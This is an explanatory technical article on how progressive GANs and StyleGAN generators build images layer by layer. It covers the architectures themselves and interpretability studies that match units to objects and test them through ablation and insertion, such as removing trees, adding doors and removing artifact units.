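# How StyleGAN and progressive GANs represent objects, lighting and reflections in their layers

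## How progressive GANs and StyleGAN build an image layer by layer

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning model that produces new images resembling those in its training set. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014. A GAN has two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image comes from the training set or the generator. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA published the progressive GAN and then three versions of StyleGAN. These models produce realistic pictures of faces, rooms and buildings, and many later GANs are based on them.

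These generators also became a common way to study how a network stores what it has learned about the visual world. They draw trees and lamps in plausible places, although nobody labels those objects in the training pictures. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether objects emerge merely as patterns of pixels or whether the generator contains internal variables that match the objects a person would name. If it does, the next questions are where those variables are and whether changing them changes the picture. The generator's architecture determines where researchers can look for them.

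### The parts of a generator

Training is a contest over a single quantity. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, give its original form:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $z$ a random code, $G(z)$ the image that the generator makes from it, and $D$ the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. Because both networks are differentiable, the training procedure can use the discriminator's estimate to compute the direction in which to adjust each of the generator's weights (its adjustable numbers). The discriminator is not needed after training, so questions about where a GAN represents things are nearly always about the generator.

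These generators consist mainly of convolutional layers. Each one takes in a stack of grids of numbers and outputs another stack. It computes each output number by taking a weighted sum over a small patch of the input, usually 3×3 grid positions across all the input grids, and passing the result through a simple nonlinear function. In the progressive GAN, this function leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so it processes the top left of the picture the same way as the bottom right.

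A layer outputs a feature map, which is a grid with many channels at each position. Each channel is called a unit. A layer with 512 units on an 8×8 grid outputs 32,768 numbers. If the finished image is 256 pixels wide, each grid position corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels. Terms vary somewhat between papers, and the NVIDIA group often uses "feature map" to mean a single channel.

### The progressive GAN

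*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced the generator that the earliest of these experiments examined. Its code of 512 numbers enters only at the first layer, which spreads it over a 4×4 grid with 512 channels. A second convolution works on the same grid. The network then doubles the resolution by copying each value into a 2×2 square and applies two more convolutions, repeating these steps until the grid reaches 1024×1024. After every 3×3 convolution, a normalisation step rescales the channel values at each grid position to a fixed overall length, which keeps the signal from growing out of control. A final 1×1 convolution turns the 16 channels that remain at each pixel into red, green and blue.

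Progressive GANs are named for their training schedule. Training starts with 4×4-pixel images and a generator that has only its first two layers. After the discriminator has processed 800,000 real images, a new block of layers for 8×8 images fades in over the next 800,000. During this time, the output is a mixture of the old image, enlarged, and the new one, whose share rises steadily from 0 to 1. Training then continues for another 800,000 images to stabilize the network before the next block is added. The discriminator mirrors the generator and grows with it, and all the older layers keep training. Karras and colleagues expected the network to learn large-scale structure first and then finer detail. With progressive training, they often reached comparable quality two to six times faster.

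Everything in a picture from this generator has to pass through the first 4×4 grid. Anyone who wants to alter a middle layer alone has to overwrite its units directly, since the latent code can't control that layer separately. The design also makes fine detail harder to generate. The exact position of each hair or skin pore is essentially random, and the network has to produce that randomness from earlier activations because it has no other source. This uses up capacity and tends to leave visible repeating patterns.

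### StyleGAN: a style for every layer

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) kept the stack of convolutions but changed how the code reaches it. The stack now starts from a learned constant, a 4×4 grid with 512 channels that is the same for every image. The code $z$ goes instead into a mapping network of eight fully connected layers, which outputs another list of 512 numbers, $w$. Researchers call the space of input codes Z and the space of mapped codes W.

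The argument for the mapping network is that codes in Z are drawn from a fixed distribution, yet the images have to match the frequencies in the training data. If the training set has no long-haired men, for example, Z must have no region that produces them, so the relation between Z and the properties "male" and "long-haired" has to curve around the gap. The mapping network determines the distribution of W, so it can undo much of this curvature. Karras and colleagues expected training to encourage this, because realistic images should be easier to generate from a representation in which the factors of variation are separate.

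From $w$, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) computes a "style" for each layer, with two numbers per channel, a scale $y_s$ and a shift $y_b$. The layer applies them to each of its channels $x_i$ by an operation called adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

StyleGAN first removes each channel's mean and spread, then sets new ones from the style. This is why we can expect different layers to control different things. Each style sets how much each channel matters in the next convolution, and the following normalisation then removes the statistics that style set. Each style therefore directly controls one convolution, which also makes it practical to feed different codes to different layers (style mixing).

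The third change is that the network adds a grid of random noise after each convolution, scaled by a learned factor for each channel. Karras and colleagues held the code fixed, drew 100 different sets of noise, and measured how much each pixel varied. The variation was mainly in hair, silhouettes and parts of the background, with some in the reflections in the eyes, while pose and identity stayed the same. They argue that a style can control pose or lighting coherently because it applies one value to the whole grid, whereas noise differs from pixel to pixel and would make either inconsistent across the image.

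The StyleGAN paper measures image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID passes a large set of generated images and a set of real ones through a standard image classifier and measures the distance between the two distributions of internal features, so lower is better. On FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs introduced in the same paper, FID fell from 8.04 for the progressive GAN to 4.40 for StyleGAN. Most of that drop (to 5.25) came from a different loss, longer training and better settings before styles were added, and styles and noise account for the rest. FID has a known weakness, because classifiers of this kind respond more to texture than to shape. In later work, the NVIDIA group showed generators with identical FID but plainly different image quality.

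### StyleGAN2 and the path of one code

Most StyleGAN images contained a small blob that looked like a drop of water. It appeared in every channel from the 64×64 layers onwards, even when it wasn't visible in the final image. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) traced the blob to AdaIN, which normalises each channel separately and so destroys information about the channels' relative strengths. The paper suggests that a strong local spike dominates a channel's statistics, which lets the network set the strength of the signal everywhere else. Removing the normalisation eliminated the blobs.

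StyleGAN2, the generator that came out of this work, moves the style into the weights of the convolution. If $w_{ijk}$ is the weight from input channel $i$ to output channel $j$ at position $k$ of the 3×3 patch (here $w$ stands for weights, not for the code), the style supplies one number $s_i$ per input channel, and

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \, w_{ijk}, \qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} w'^{\,2}_{ijk} + \epsilon}}$$

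Multiplying the weights by $s_i$ has the same effect as multiplying the channel by $s_i$. The division then returns each output channel to roughly unit standard deviation. It relies on statistical assumptions about the input, whereas AdaIN uses statistics computed from the actual image. There is no longer a shift, so a single number controls each channel.

Karras and colleagues also abandoned progressive growing, because it made details stick to preferred places. For example, teeth stayed aligned with the camera while the head turned. In StyleGAN2, every resolution has its own small colour-output layer ("tRGB"), and the final image is the sum of these outputs, each enlarged to full size. This made it possible to measure how much each resolution contributes. Early in training, the low resolutions supplied most of the image, and the balance then moved towards the higher ones, much as in progressive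 growing, so a network can learn in coarse-to-fine order without growing. The measurements also showed that the 1024×1024 layers added little more than sharpening. Doubling the number of channels from 64×64 upwards corrected this and lowered FID on FFHQ from 3.31 to 2.84.

In a 1024×1024 StyleGAN2, the mapping network turns $z$, a code of 512 random numbers, into $w$, another 512 numbers. Every layer receives the same $w$ and uses its own affine map to convert it into scaling factors. The second convolution at 256×256, for example, reads 128 channels, so its affine map converts the 512 numbers into 128 factors, one for each channel. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, named the full set of these factors StyleSpace, or S. It has 9,088 dimensions, called style channels, of which 6,048 scale the channels that enter ordinary convolutions and 3,040 belong to the colour-output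 layers. When Wu and colleagues disturbed the style channels of the colour-output layers, only colour changed, not shape.

For convenience, researchers also use W+, a space between W and S in which each of the 18 layers gets its own $w$, giving 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions. Both W+ and S allow far more combinations of settings than occur in training, where all the scaling factors derive from one 512-number code, or from two when training mixes styles. An edit in either space can therefore produce a combination that never occurred in training. Researchers usually edit an image by adding a fixed vector, called a direction or offset, to its code. This changes the settings of every layer at once in W, but can change as little as one style channel in S.

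### Layer numbers and resolutions

A phrase such as "layer 5" means different things in different papers. Bau and colleagues count the convolutions of a progressive GAN from 1. Work in W+ usually counts from 0 and has one number for each code that a layer can receive. Wu and colleagues count from 0 as well, but give the colour-output layers numbers of their own, so that their index runs ahead of the W+ index. By resolution, the systems line up like this:

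| Resolution | Progressive GAN layers (from 1) | Units in each | W+ layers (from 0) | StyleSpace layers: convolutions | StyleSpace layer: colour output | Style channels: convolutions; colour output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1, 2 | 512 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 512; 512 |
| 8×8 | 3, 4 | 512 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 4 | 512 + 512; 512 |
| 16×16 | 5, 6 | 512 | 4, 5 | 5, 6 | 7 | 512 + 512; 512 |
| 32×32 | 7, 8 | 512 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 10 | 512 + 512; 512 |
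| 64×64 | 9, 10 | 256 | 8, 9 | 11, 12 | 13 | 512 + 512; 512 |
| 128×128 | 11, 12 | 128 | 10, 11 | 14, 15 | 16 | 512 + 256; 256 |
| 256×256 | 13, 14 | 64 | 12, 13 | 17, 18 | 19 | 256 + 128; 128 |
| 512×512 | 15, 16 | 32 | 14, 15 | 20, 21 | 22 | 128 + 64; 64 |
| 1024×1024 | 17, 18 | 16 | 16, 17 | 23, 24 | 25 | 64 + 32; 32 |

A generator for smaller images stops at an earlier row. It has 14 layers for 256×256 images, 16 for 512×512 and 18 for 1024×1024. The bedroom model of Wu and colleagues ends at 128×128 and has 5,376 style channels for its convolutions. The progressive GAN that Bau and colleagues dissected has 14 convolutions, so it produces 256×256 images. Most of their results come from "layer4", the second convolution on the 8×8 grid.

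The layers of the progressive GAN match the W+ layers, apart from a shift of one in the numbering and a difference at 4×4. At that resolution, StyleGAN2 has one convolution where the progressive GAN has two, and W+ layer 1 drives only a colour output. A unit is also part of a layer's output, while a StyleGAN2 style channel scales part of a layer's input. For example, style channel 100 of the second 16×16 convolution acts on the output of the first 16×16 convolution. Comparisons between a unit in one study and a style channel in another can therefore easily be off by a layer.

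None of this carries over to StyleGAN3. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) noticed that fur and hair in StyleGAN2 videos seemed glued to the screen while the animal or person moved beneath them. Coarse layers determined whether a detail was present, but its exact position came from accidental clues about the pixel grid, such as image borders, the noise inputs, and faint traces left by imperfect enlargement. To remove these clues, they replaced the learned constant with a set of smooth waves (Fourier features) that the network can shift and rotate, dropped the noise inputs, and used much stronger filters. FID stayed about the same. StyleGAN3 has 14 layers whatever the output size, so its layer numbers do not correspond to the resolutions above. StyleGAN2's channels all appear to record the strength of some signal, but some of StyleGAN3's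 carry phase, which amounts to a coordinate system attached to the surfaces in the picture.

### Four meanings of "localised"

A claim that a generator localises trees or lighting may refer to a layer, a channel, a region of the image or a direction in the weights.

- **In a layer.** Changing the code or the units at certain layers changes the property, and changing them elsewhere does not. The property may still be spread over all 512 channels there.
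- **In a channel.** One unit or one style channel, or a handful of them, is enough to control the property.
- **In a region of the image.** The change stays inside the mouth, say, or the bed, and leaves the other pixels alone.
- **In a direction of the weights.** The weights of a convolution form a matrix that turns patterns of input channels into patterns of output channels. A rule that this pattern produces that one can occupy a single direction of the matrix without belonging to any particular unit.

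A style channel of a colour-output layer is a single number at a known layer, but changing it affects the whole object or the whole image. A change to the weights affects every picture the generator makes from then on, whereas a change to a unit or a code affects only the current picture.

### Correlation, decoding and intervention

A unit being active where there are trees is only weak evidence that it represents trees. Bau and colleagues measured this agreement by comparing units with the output of a segmentation network, a separate model trained to label each pixel with an object class. They noted that a unit can correlate strongly with an object without causing it to appear in the image. For example, the unit might respond to something that often appears next to trees.

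Decoding means training a second model to read a property off the generator's activations or codes. Success is limited evidence about how the generator works. Bau and colleagues point out that later layers turn a feature map into the finished image, so the feature map must contain the information about every visible object. The codes must contain it too. Wu and colleagues trained regressors to predict 31 facial attributes from Z and from W, and scored them at 0.72 and 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. Because $w$ is computed from $z$, it can't contain information that $z$ lacks, but a regressor can extract the information more easily from $w$. A decoding result is therefore most informative when the decoder is very simple, and even then it doesn't show whether the later layers use what the decoder found.

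Answering that last question requires an intervention. The researcher sets some units to zero (ablation) or to a high value (insertion), or shifts a style channel, and observes how the image changes. Bau and colleagues define a layer as explicitly representing an object if its units can be divided into a set on which the object mainly depends and a remainder that hardly affects it. Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so failing to remove trees by silencing a single unit proves little. But Wu and colleagues warn that too strong a manipulation produces unrealistic images, on which the classifiers that score the result behave unpredictably.

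All of these methods need the code that produced the image, but a photograph has none. GAN inversion therefore searches for a code that makes the generator reproduce the photograph. Researchers often measure the match with LPIPS, which compares the two images' features inside an image-recognition network, weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity. A lower LPIPS means a closer match. In the StyleGAN2 work, Karras and colleagues searched in W and recovered the generator's own images almost perfectly, but their reconstructions of real training photographs differed clearly from the originals. A search in W+ gets closer, but it can also reproduce pictures that should have no code, which affects editing. Wu and colleagues found that reconstructions were most faithful in S, then W+, then W, while later edits looked most natural in W, then W+, then S.

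### GANs in 2025 and 2026

Most work on image generation has moved from GANs to other kinds of model. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in many small steps, and flow models learn a path from random samples to images. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes diffusion as the foundation of many current text-to-image systems. GANs are attractive because they are fast, needing only a single pass through the network to generate an image.

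In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) aimed to show that GANs do not deserve their reputation for being difficult to train. They removed StyleGAN2's mapping network, styles, noise inputs and various training tricks, which worsened FID on 256×256 faces from 7.52 to 12.46 in short training runs. They then added a loss that compares each generated image with a real one, added penalties that keep the discriminator's gradients small, and modernised the convolutions. The resulting model, R3GAN, scored 7.05 in the same short runs. Fully trained, it scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a latent diffusion model that needs 200 passes per image. Some other GANs score lower still, but their discriminators use a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and Huang and colleagues argue that this makes their FID look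 better than it should.

On ImageNet at 256×256, a harder test because the pictures show a thousand kinds of thing, *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) lowered the best one-step FID from 3.43 to 2.18 with a GAN built from transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) improves on this with a flow-based generator that also works in one step and scores 1.29. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), which proposes a better way to train transformer GANs, acknowledges that GANs have often scaled less well than their rivals. GANs are still used where data are scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to synthesise embryo images.

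Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R3GAN is currently unsuited to image editing, because they left out the features that make inversion and disentangled control easy. It has no W, W+ or StyleSpace, so methods that turn a style channel up or down can't be used on it. Its convolutions still have units, so ablation and insertion remain possible in principle.

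## Units that stand for objects in a progressive GAN

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues examined progressive GANs trained on LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of place, such as living rooms, kitchens and churches. They first matched units to objects, then used ablation and insertion to test how the units affected the picture.

### Matching a unit to an object

The method enlarges a unit's grid of numbers (8×8 in layer 4) to the size of the picture and marks every pixel where the value exceeds a threshold. It then compares the marked area, or mask, with the area that a segmentation network labels as a sofa, for example. The score is the intersection over union (IoU). If one mask has 100 pixels, the other has 80, and 60 pixels lie in both, the two together cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. Over many pictures, the formula for unit $u$ and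 object class $c$ is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the unit's enlarged map, $t_{u,c}$ the threshold, $s_c(x)$ the segmentation mask for class $c$ in picture $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ an average over random codes. The bars count pixels. Because the formula averages before it divides, pictures with a large sofa count for more than pictures with a small one. Bau and colleagues set the threshold for each pair of unit and class on a separate set of pictures. They chose the value that makes the unit's mask most informative about the object, measured as the mutual information of the two masks divided by their joint entropy.

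The segmentation network can label 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. To find units for parts, Bau and colleagues also split every object into its top, bottom, left and right halves. They then label each unit with its best-scoring class and count it as a match if the IoU is above 0.05 and the two masks agree on more than 75% of the pixels.

One of the best matches is unit 65 in layer 3 of a dining-room model, which matches tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 pictures. The tables differ in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit can't be responding to one fixed pattern of pixels. Unit 37 in layer 4 of a living-room model matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. The dining-room layer has 31 units that match tables or parts of tables, and the living-room layer has 65 that match sofas.

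If the two masks are equally large, an IoU of 0.34 means that each covers about half of the other. A perfect score is impossible because an 8×8 grid is too coarse to trace a table leg. The segmentation network also makes mistakes; Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report its own mean IoU as 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts in a follow-up in PNAS, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*.

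Low scores are more of a problem. Two unrelated masks that each cover 10% of the picture will, on average, overlap in 1% of it and together cover 19%. That gives an IoU of 0.053 and agreement on 82% of the pixels, enough to pass both tests. A score just above the cut-off therefore means little for something as large and common as a ceiling or a floor. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes a similar criticism of the image-classifier version of this method, where a cut-off of 0.04 was given without justification.

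### Where the object units are

Bau and colleagues applied the matching to every layer of a living-room model with 14 convolutional layers. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, gives the counts for each layer. The first eight layers look like this:

| Layer | Grid | Units | Object units | Part units | Material units | Share of units matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
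| 1 | 4×4 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | under 1% |
| 2 | 4×4 | 512 | 97 | 63 | 5 | 32% |
| 3 | 8×8 | 512 | 86 | 121 | 10 | 42% |
| 4 | 8×8 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
| 5 | 16×16 | 512 | 75 | 153 | 19 | 48% |
| 6 | 16×16 | 512 | 72 | 129 | 16 | 42% |
| 7 | 32×32 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
| 8 | 32×32 | 256 | 51 | 52 | 12 | 45% |

(These models have 256 units in layers 7 and 8, half as many as the 1024×1024 generator has at that resolution.)

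Layer 1, a single step away from the random code, has almost nothing that corresponds to an object. Its two matches are units that tend to respond to the ceiling. Bau and colleagues describe layers 4 to 7 as having many object and part units, and from layer 10 onwards they found mostly materials, edges and colours. But in the table, layer 2 already has more object units than any of the next six layers, though the variety of objects peaks in layers 4 to 6. The thesis illustrates layer 2 with a window unit and a floor unit, while layer 4 also has a unit for fireplaces.

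The kitchen model in the 2020 study peaks at layer 5, where Bau and colleagues counted 19 units for objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours. They also dissected VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 types of place. Its last convolutional layer had the most object classes, with 51. One would expect this if the two networks do roughly opposite jobs, since a classifier takes in pixels and a generator produces them.

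A newer study on a different GAN supports the same order. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) removed filters from a small DCGAN, an older type of GAN, that generates faces, and recorded how every pixel changed. Filters in the first layer affected large facial features, later ones affected edges and textures, and the three in the last layer supplied red, green and blue. The method didn't rely on labels, so the result doesn't depend on a segmentation network.

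Object units appear gradually during training. In layer 4 of a bedroom model, Bau counted 27 object units at iteration 4,800 and 95 at iteration 20,000. Part units rose from 25 to 164 and material units fell from 23 to 12, while the average IoU rose from 0.045 to 0.085. The early checkpoints produce low-resolution pictures, so some of the increase may simply be because the segmentation network can label later pictures more easily. Bau and colleagues also found over 40% more types of object, part and material among the units when the discriminator received statistics on the variety within each batch of pictures. Adding the normalisation step after each convolution raised the number of matching units by another 19%.

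### How reliable the labels are

Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human ones for all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room model. Online workers saw the pictures that activated a unit most strongly, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic method had given 154 of these a confident label. Its label matched the workers' word for 104, and most of the others differed only slightly ("ottoman" for "sofa", "painting" for "picture"). Other workers rated the 154 automatic labels, and most raters accepted the label in 149 cases.

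Workers rejected five labels because they looked only at the 20 pictures that activated each unit most strongly, while the method used 1,000. For one unit, the top 20 pictures mostly have highlighted sofas, but in the larger sample the unit is active on ceilings more often. The method's label arguably describes what that unit usually does better.

This is good evidence that the labels are sensible where people also see a pattern, but weaker evidence about the rest of the layer. People found no consistent word for 311 of the 512 units. The thesis reports 245 matched units in layer 4 of the living-room model, so around 90 units seem to have received an automatic label although people did not agree on a name for them. Some of those units may represent real things that are hard to recognise from highlighted patches, and some may be chance matches like those described above.

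For the other 47 units that people could name, the method had no confident label. One of these responds consistently to letterboxing, the white stripes at the top and bottom of some pictures, but the segmentation network has no label for such stripes. *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced IoU matching for image classifiers, acknowledges the same dependence on the list of labels, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) gives the example of "the corner of a room". A count of object units therefore includes only units that match a label on the list.

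The segmentation network can also mislabel units when the generated pictures are poor. In an older and weaker bedroom GAN, distorted pictures led it to label one unit "swimming pool", though with an IoU of only 0.02. Bau and colleagues suggest leaving out units when the pictures that activate them most look unrealistic. In that model, this reduced the matched units from 172 to 124 and removed spurious labels such as "sky".

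The threshold also affects the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that, in classifiers, a very strict threshold yields fewer objects, while a loose one links units to colours, textures and large regions. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) tested 100 random units and found that a lower threshold favours some categories of label over others.

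The 2020 study dropped the separate thresholds of *GAN Dissection* and marked the top 1% of each unit's values, which limits the score a unit can reach. If an object covers a tenth of all pixels, even a perfect unit can't score above 0.1. If it covers more than a quarter, no unit can reach the 0.04 that the study required. This favors small things, which may partly explain why parts outnumber whole objects in the kitchen model. It can't be the whole reason, because parts also outnumber objects in the living-room model, where the thresholds adapt to the object.

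Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring a unit's label. They deleted half of the correct object labels, or added an equal number of false ones, and checked whether the score fell as it should. IoU was one of only five measures that passed. But on units whose function they knew in advance, plain correlation separated right labels from wrong ones better, averaging 0.88 against 0.81 for IoU (1 is perfect). They think this is because a threshold throws away information and no single setting suits every unit. So IoU is a reasonable way to find candidates, but the exact number of units in each row of the table depends on the choice of measure and threshold.

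### Switching units off and on

Some units in a diffusion model match something without influencing the picture. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports 140 channels that responded selectively to visual illusions. Silencing them changed the pixels no more than silencing 140 random channels did, and amplifying them up to threefold had no consistent effect.

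To test for influence, Bau and colleagues split the generator at one layer. Call the layer's output $r$ and everything after it $f$, so that the picture is $x = f(r)$. For a set of units $U$, they produced two altered pictures:

$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

The first picture comes from ablation and the second from insertion, where $k$ is each unit's average activation at places where the object appears. All the other units keep their values when the intervention begins, though the layers that follow can react to the change. The average causal effect (ACE) of $U$ on class $c$ is the difference in how much of the object the segmentation network finds:

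$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

$P$ stands for the positions where the intervention takes place. Suppose that trees cover 30% of the area with the units on and 5% with them off, a difference of 0.25. Bau and colleagues then divide this difference by the object's usual share of the picture, so that rare objects such as doors can be compared with common ones. If trees normally cover 20% of the picture, the effect is 1.25.

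The next problem is to find the right set of units. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a strength $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. A unit with strength 0.3 moves 30% of the way to zero in the ablated picture and 30% of the way to $k$ in the other. Because the strengths are continuous and the networks are differentiable, gradient descent can adjust all 512 together:

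$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises large strengths to discourage the search from using every unit. The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit has strength 1. In each training step, half of the positions already contain the object, and the other half are places where it would appear if all the units were set to $k$. Random positions would mostly be useless for a rare object, since a door, for example, hardly ever appears in the sky. The 20 units with the highest strengths at the end form the set, which is used for every picture from that generator.

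The segmentation network both guides the search and measures the result, so a set of units that makes chairs harder to recognise would score like a set that removes them. The example pictures therefore matter as well as the numbers, and in the pictures the targeted objects are mostly gone.

### Objects that disappear and objects that shrink

In a model of conference rooms, ablating 20 units removed most of the pixels that belonged to people, and ablating different sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser under ablation but rarely disappeared. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, concludes that "not every object has a simple causal encoding".

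How easily an object can be removed also depends on the type of room. Bau and colleagues searched for 20 window units in each of five scene models. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs are in conference rooms. In some scenes, windows became smaller or fewer, or the generator replaced them with something similar, such as a painting. A window replaced by a painting is recorded as fully removed in the pixel counts, although there is still a framed rectangle on the wall.

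Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative to it. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the training pictures would seldom show these rooms without them. Face experiments by Dixit and colleagues fit this idea. When they removed a group of filters responsible for teeth, the faces smiled with closed lips and still looked realistic. Removing filters for brown hair produced blond people. But when they removed the filters for eyes along with those for teeth, a dark patch appeared in place of the eyes. Dixit and colleagues point out that a face has no natural substitute for eyes.

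The removal experiments do not exclude a simpler explanation, which is that 20 units were too few. That limit was chosen to make objects and models comparable. If a generator spreads chairs over 60 or 70 units, as the living-room model seems to do with sofas, ablating 20 would leave much of the chair signal intact. Common objects probably have more units, and they are also the ones without alternatives, so the two explanations predict much the same results. Ablating more units until the chairs were gone would help to separate them. Either way, the failure to remove chairs with 20 units isn't evidence that the generator has no representation of chairs, and whether single units are the right thing to look for is a separate question.

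### Trees, and the walls behind them

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on a larger scale with trees in a church model. They skipped the optimisation and ablated the 20 units in layer 4 with the highest IoU for trees. Over 10,000 random pictures, this reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Ranking units by IoU is thus enough to find ones with a real effect, although nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

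Walls and windows appeared where a tree had covered part of a church. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had computed more of the building than it finally showed, and that it has a structured model of the scene beyond the visible pixels. The result shows that trees and buildings are represented separately enough that one can be removed without the other. It is less clear whether the hidden walls existed beforehand. The ten convolutional layers after layer 4 could instead have filled the gap once the tree signal was gone, using the building on either side as a guide. Looking for building features at the covered positions before the ablation would test this.

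In the same study, Bau and colleagues tested unit 314 in the kitchen model, which responds to parts of windows. They tried to use only the unit's peak activation to tell 800 pictures in which windows filled more than 5% of the area from 800 in which they did not. They were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But some pictures had large windows even though unit 314 was not active at all, so other units must be able to produce them.

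They ran a comparable test on the classifier, VGG-16, which recognised ski resorts with 81.4% accuracy (guessing would again give 50%). Removing the four most important units in its last convolutional layer, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. Nobody showed that 20 tree units in the generator can similarly produce a tree without the rest of the layer, and the insertion experiments suggest that they probably can't.

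### Doors that appear only on buildings

Bau and colleagues tried to add doors to church pictures by setting 20 door units in layer 4 to their usual values for doors at a single position of the 8×8 grid. On a building, this produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the wall around it. It worked best where there were bricks or a window. If a door was already there, it became larger. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

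The 2020 study tried the insertion at every grid position of 10,000 pictures, this time with the 20 units that had the highest IoU for doors. Again, doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. The restriction to buildings therefore doesn't depend on how one chooses the units.

Bau and colleagues traced the effect through the network by measuring how much every channel changed, relative to its average size, at each later layer. The change grows until it peaks at layer 12. By layer 14, the last convolution before the conversion to colours, it is larger for insertions on buildings than for insertions near trees or sky. They describe this as a veto, meaning that later layers can suppress a door inserted at layer 4.

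So the 20 door units control much less than their label suggests. They influence whether a door appears, but the surroundings determine its style and, ultimately, whether it appears at all. The information that doors belong on buildings must be in how the later layers combine the door signal with the signals around it. Bau and colleagues say they don't know how the later layers suppress the door signal.

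The word "veto" may be slightly too strong, because it suggests that training taught the generator to block doors in the sky. The generator probably never activates its door units in the sky by itself, so training would have had little reason to develop a block. A door may instead need both door units and wall features, and the sky lacks the wall features. Both explanations predict the same pictures, but a researcher testing the first would look for channels that actively counteract the door, while one testing the second would look for weights that multiply or add up evidence from the door units and wall features.

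GANPaint, the interactive tool that came out of this work, depends on this sensitivity to context. A user picks a concept such as "dome" and paints over part of the picture. The program activates the 20 units for domes in that area, and the later layers fit the new dome to the existing building.

### Units that spoil the picture

Some units correspond to visual defects. Bau and colleagues went through the ten pictures that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer 4 and noted the units whose pictures had visible flaws. Finding 20 such units took about ten minutes. They then generated 10,000 pictures in which these units were highly active and compared them with 50,000 real photographs:

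| Units set to zero | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 chosen by eye | 27.14 |
| 20 random units | 43.17 |
| 20 chosen automatically | 27.6 |
| 30 chosen by either method | 26.1 |

People also preferred the repaired picture to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% after ablating random units. Removing 20 arbitrary units from a layer hardly changes quality, so the improvement comes from removing these particular units. The pictures were picked for being bad, though, so the gain is little evidence about the generator's average output. *On the Units of GANs* reports somewhat different figures for the test (FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11, and a preference of 79.0%), which also show an improvement.

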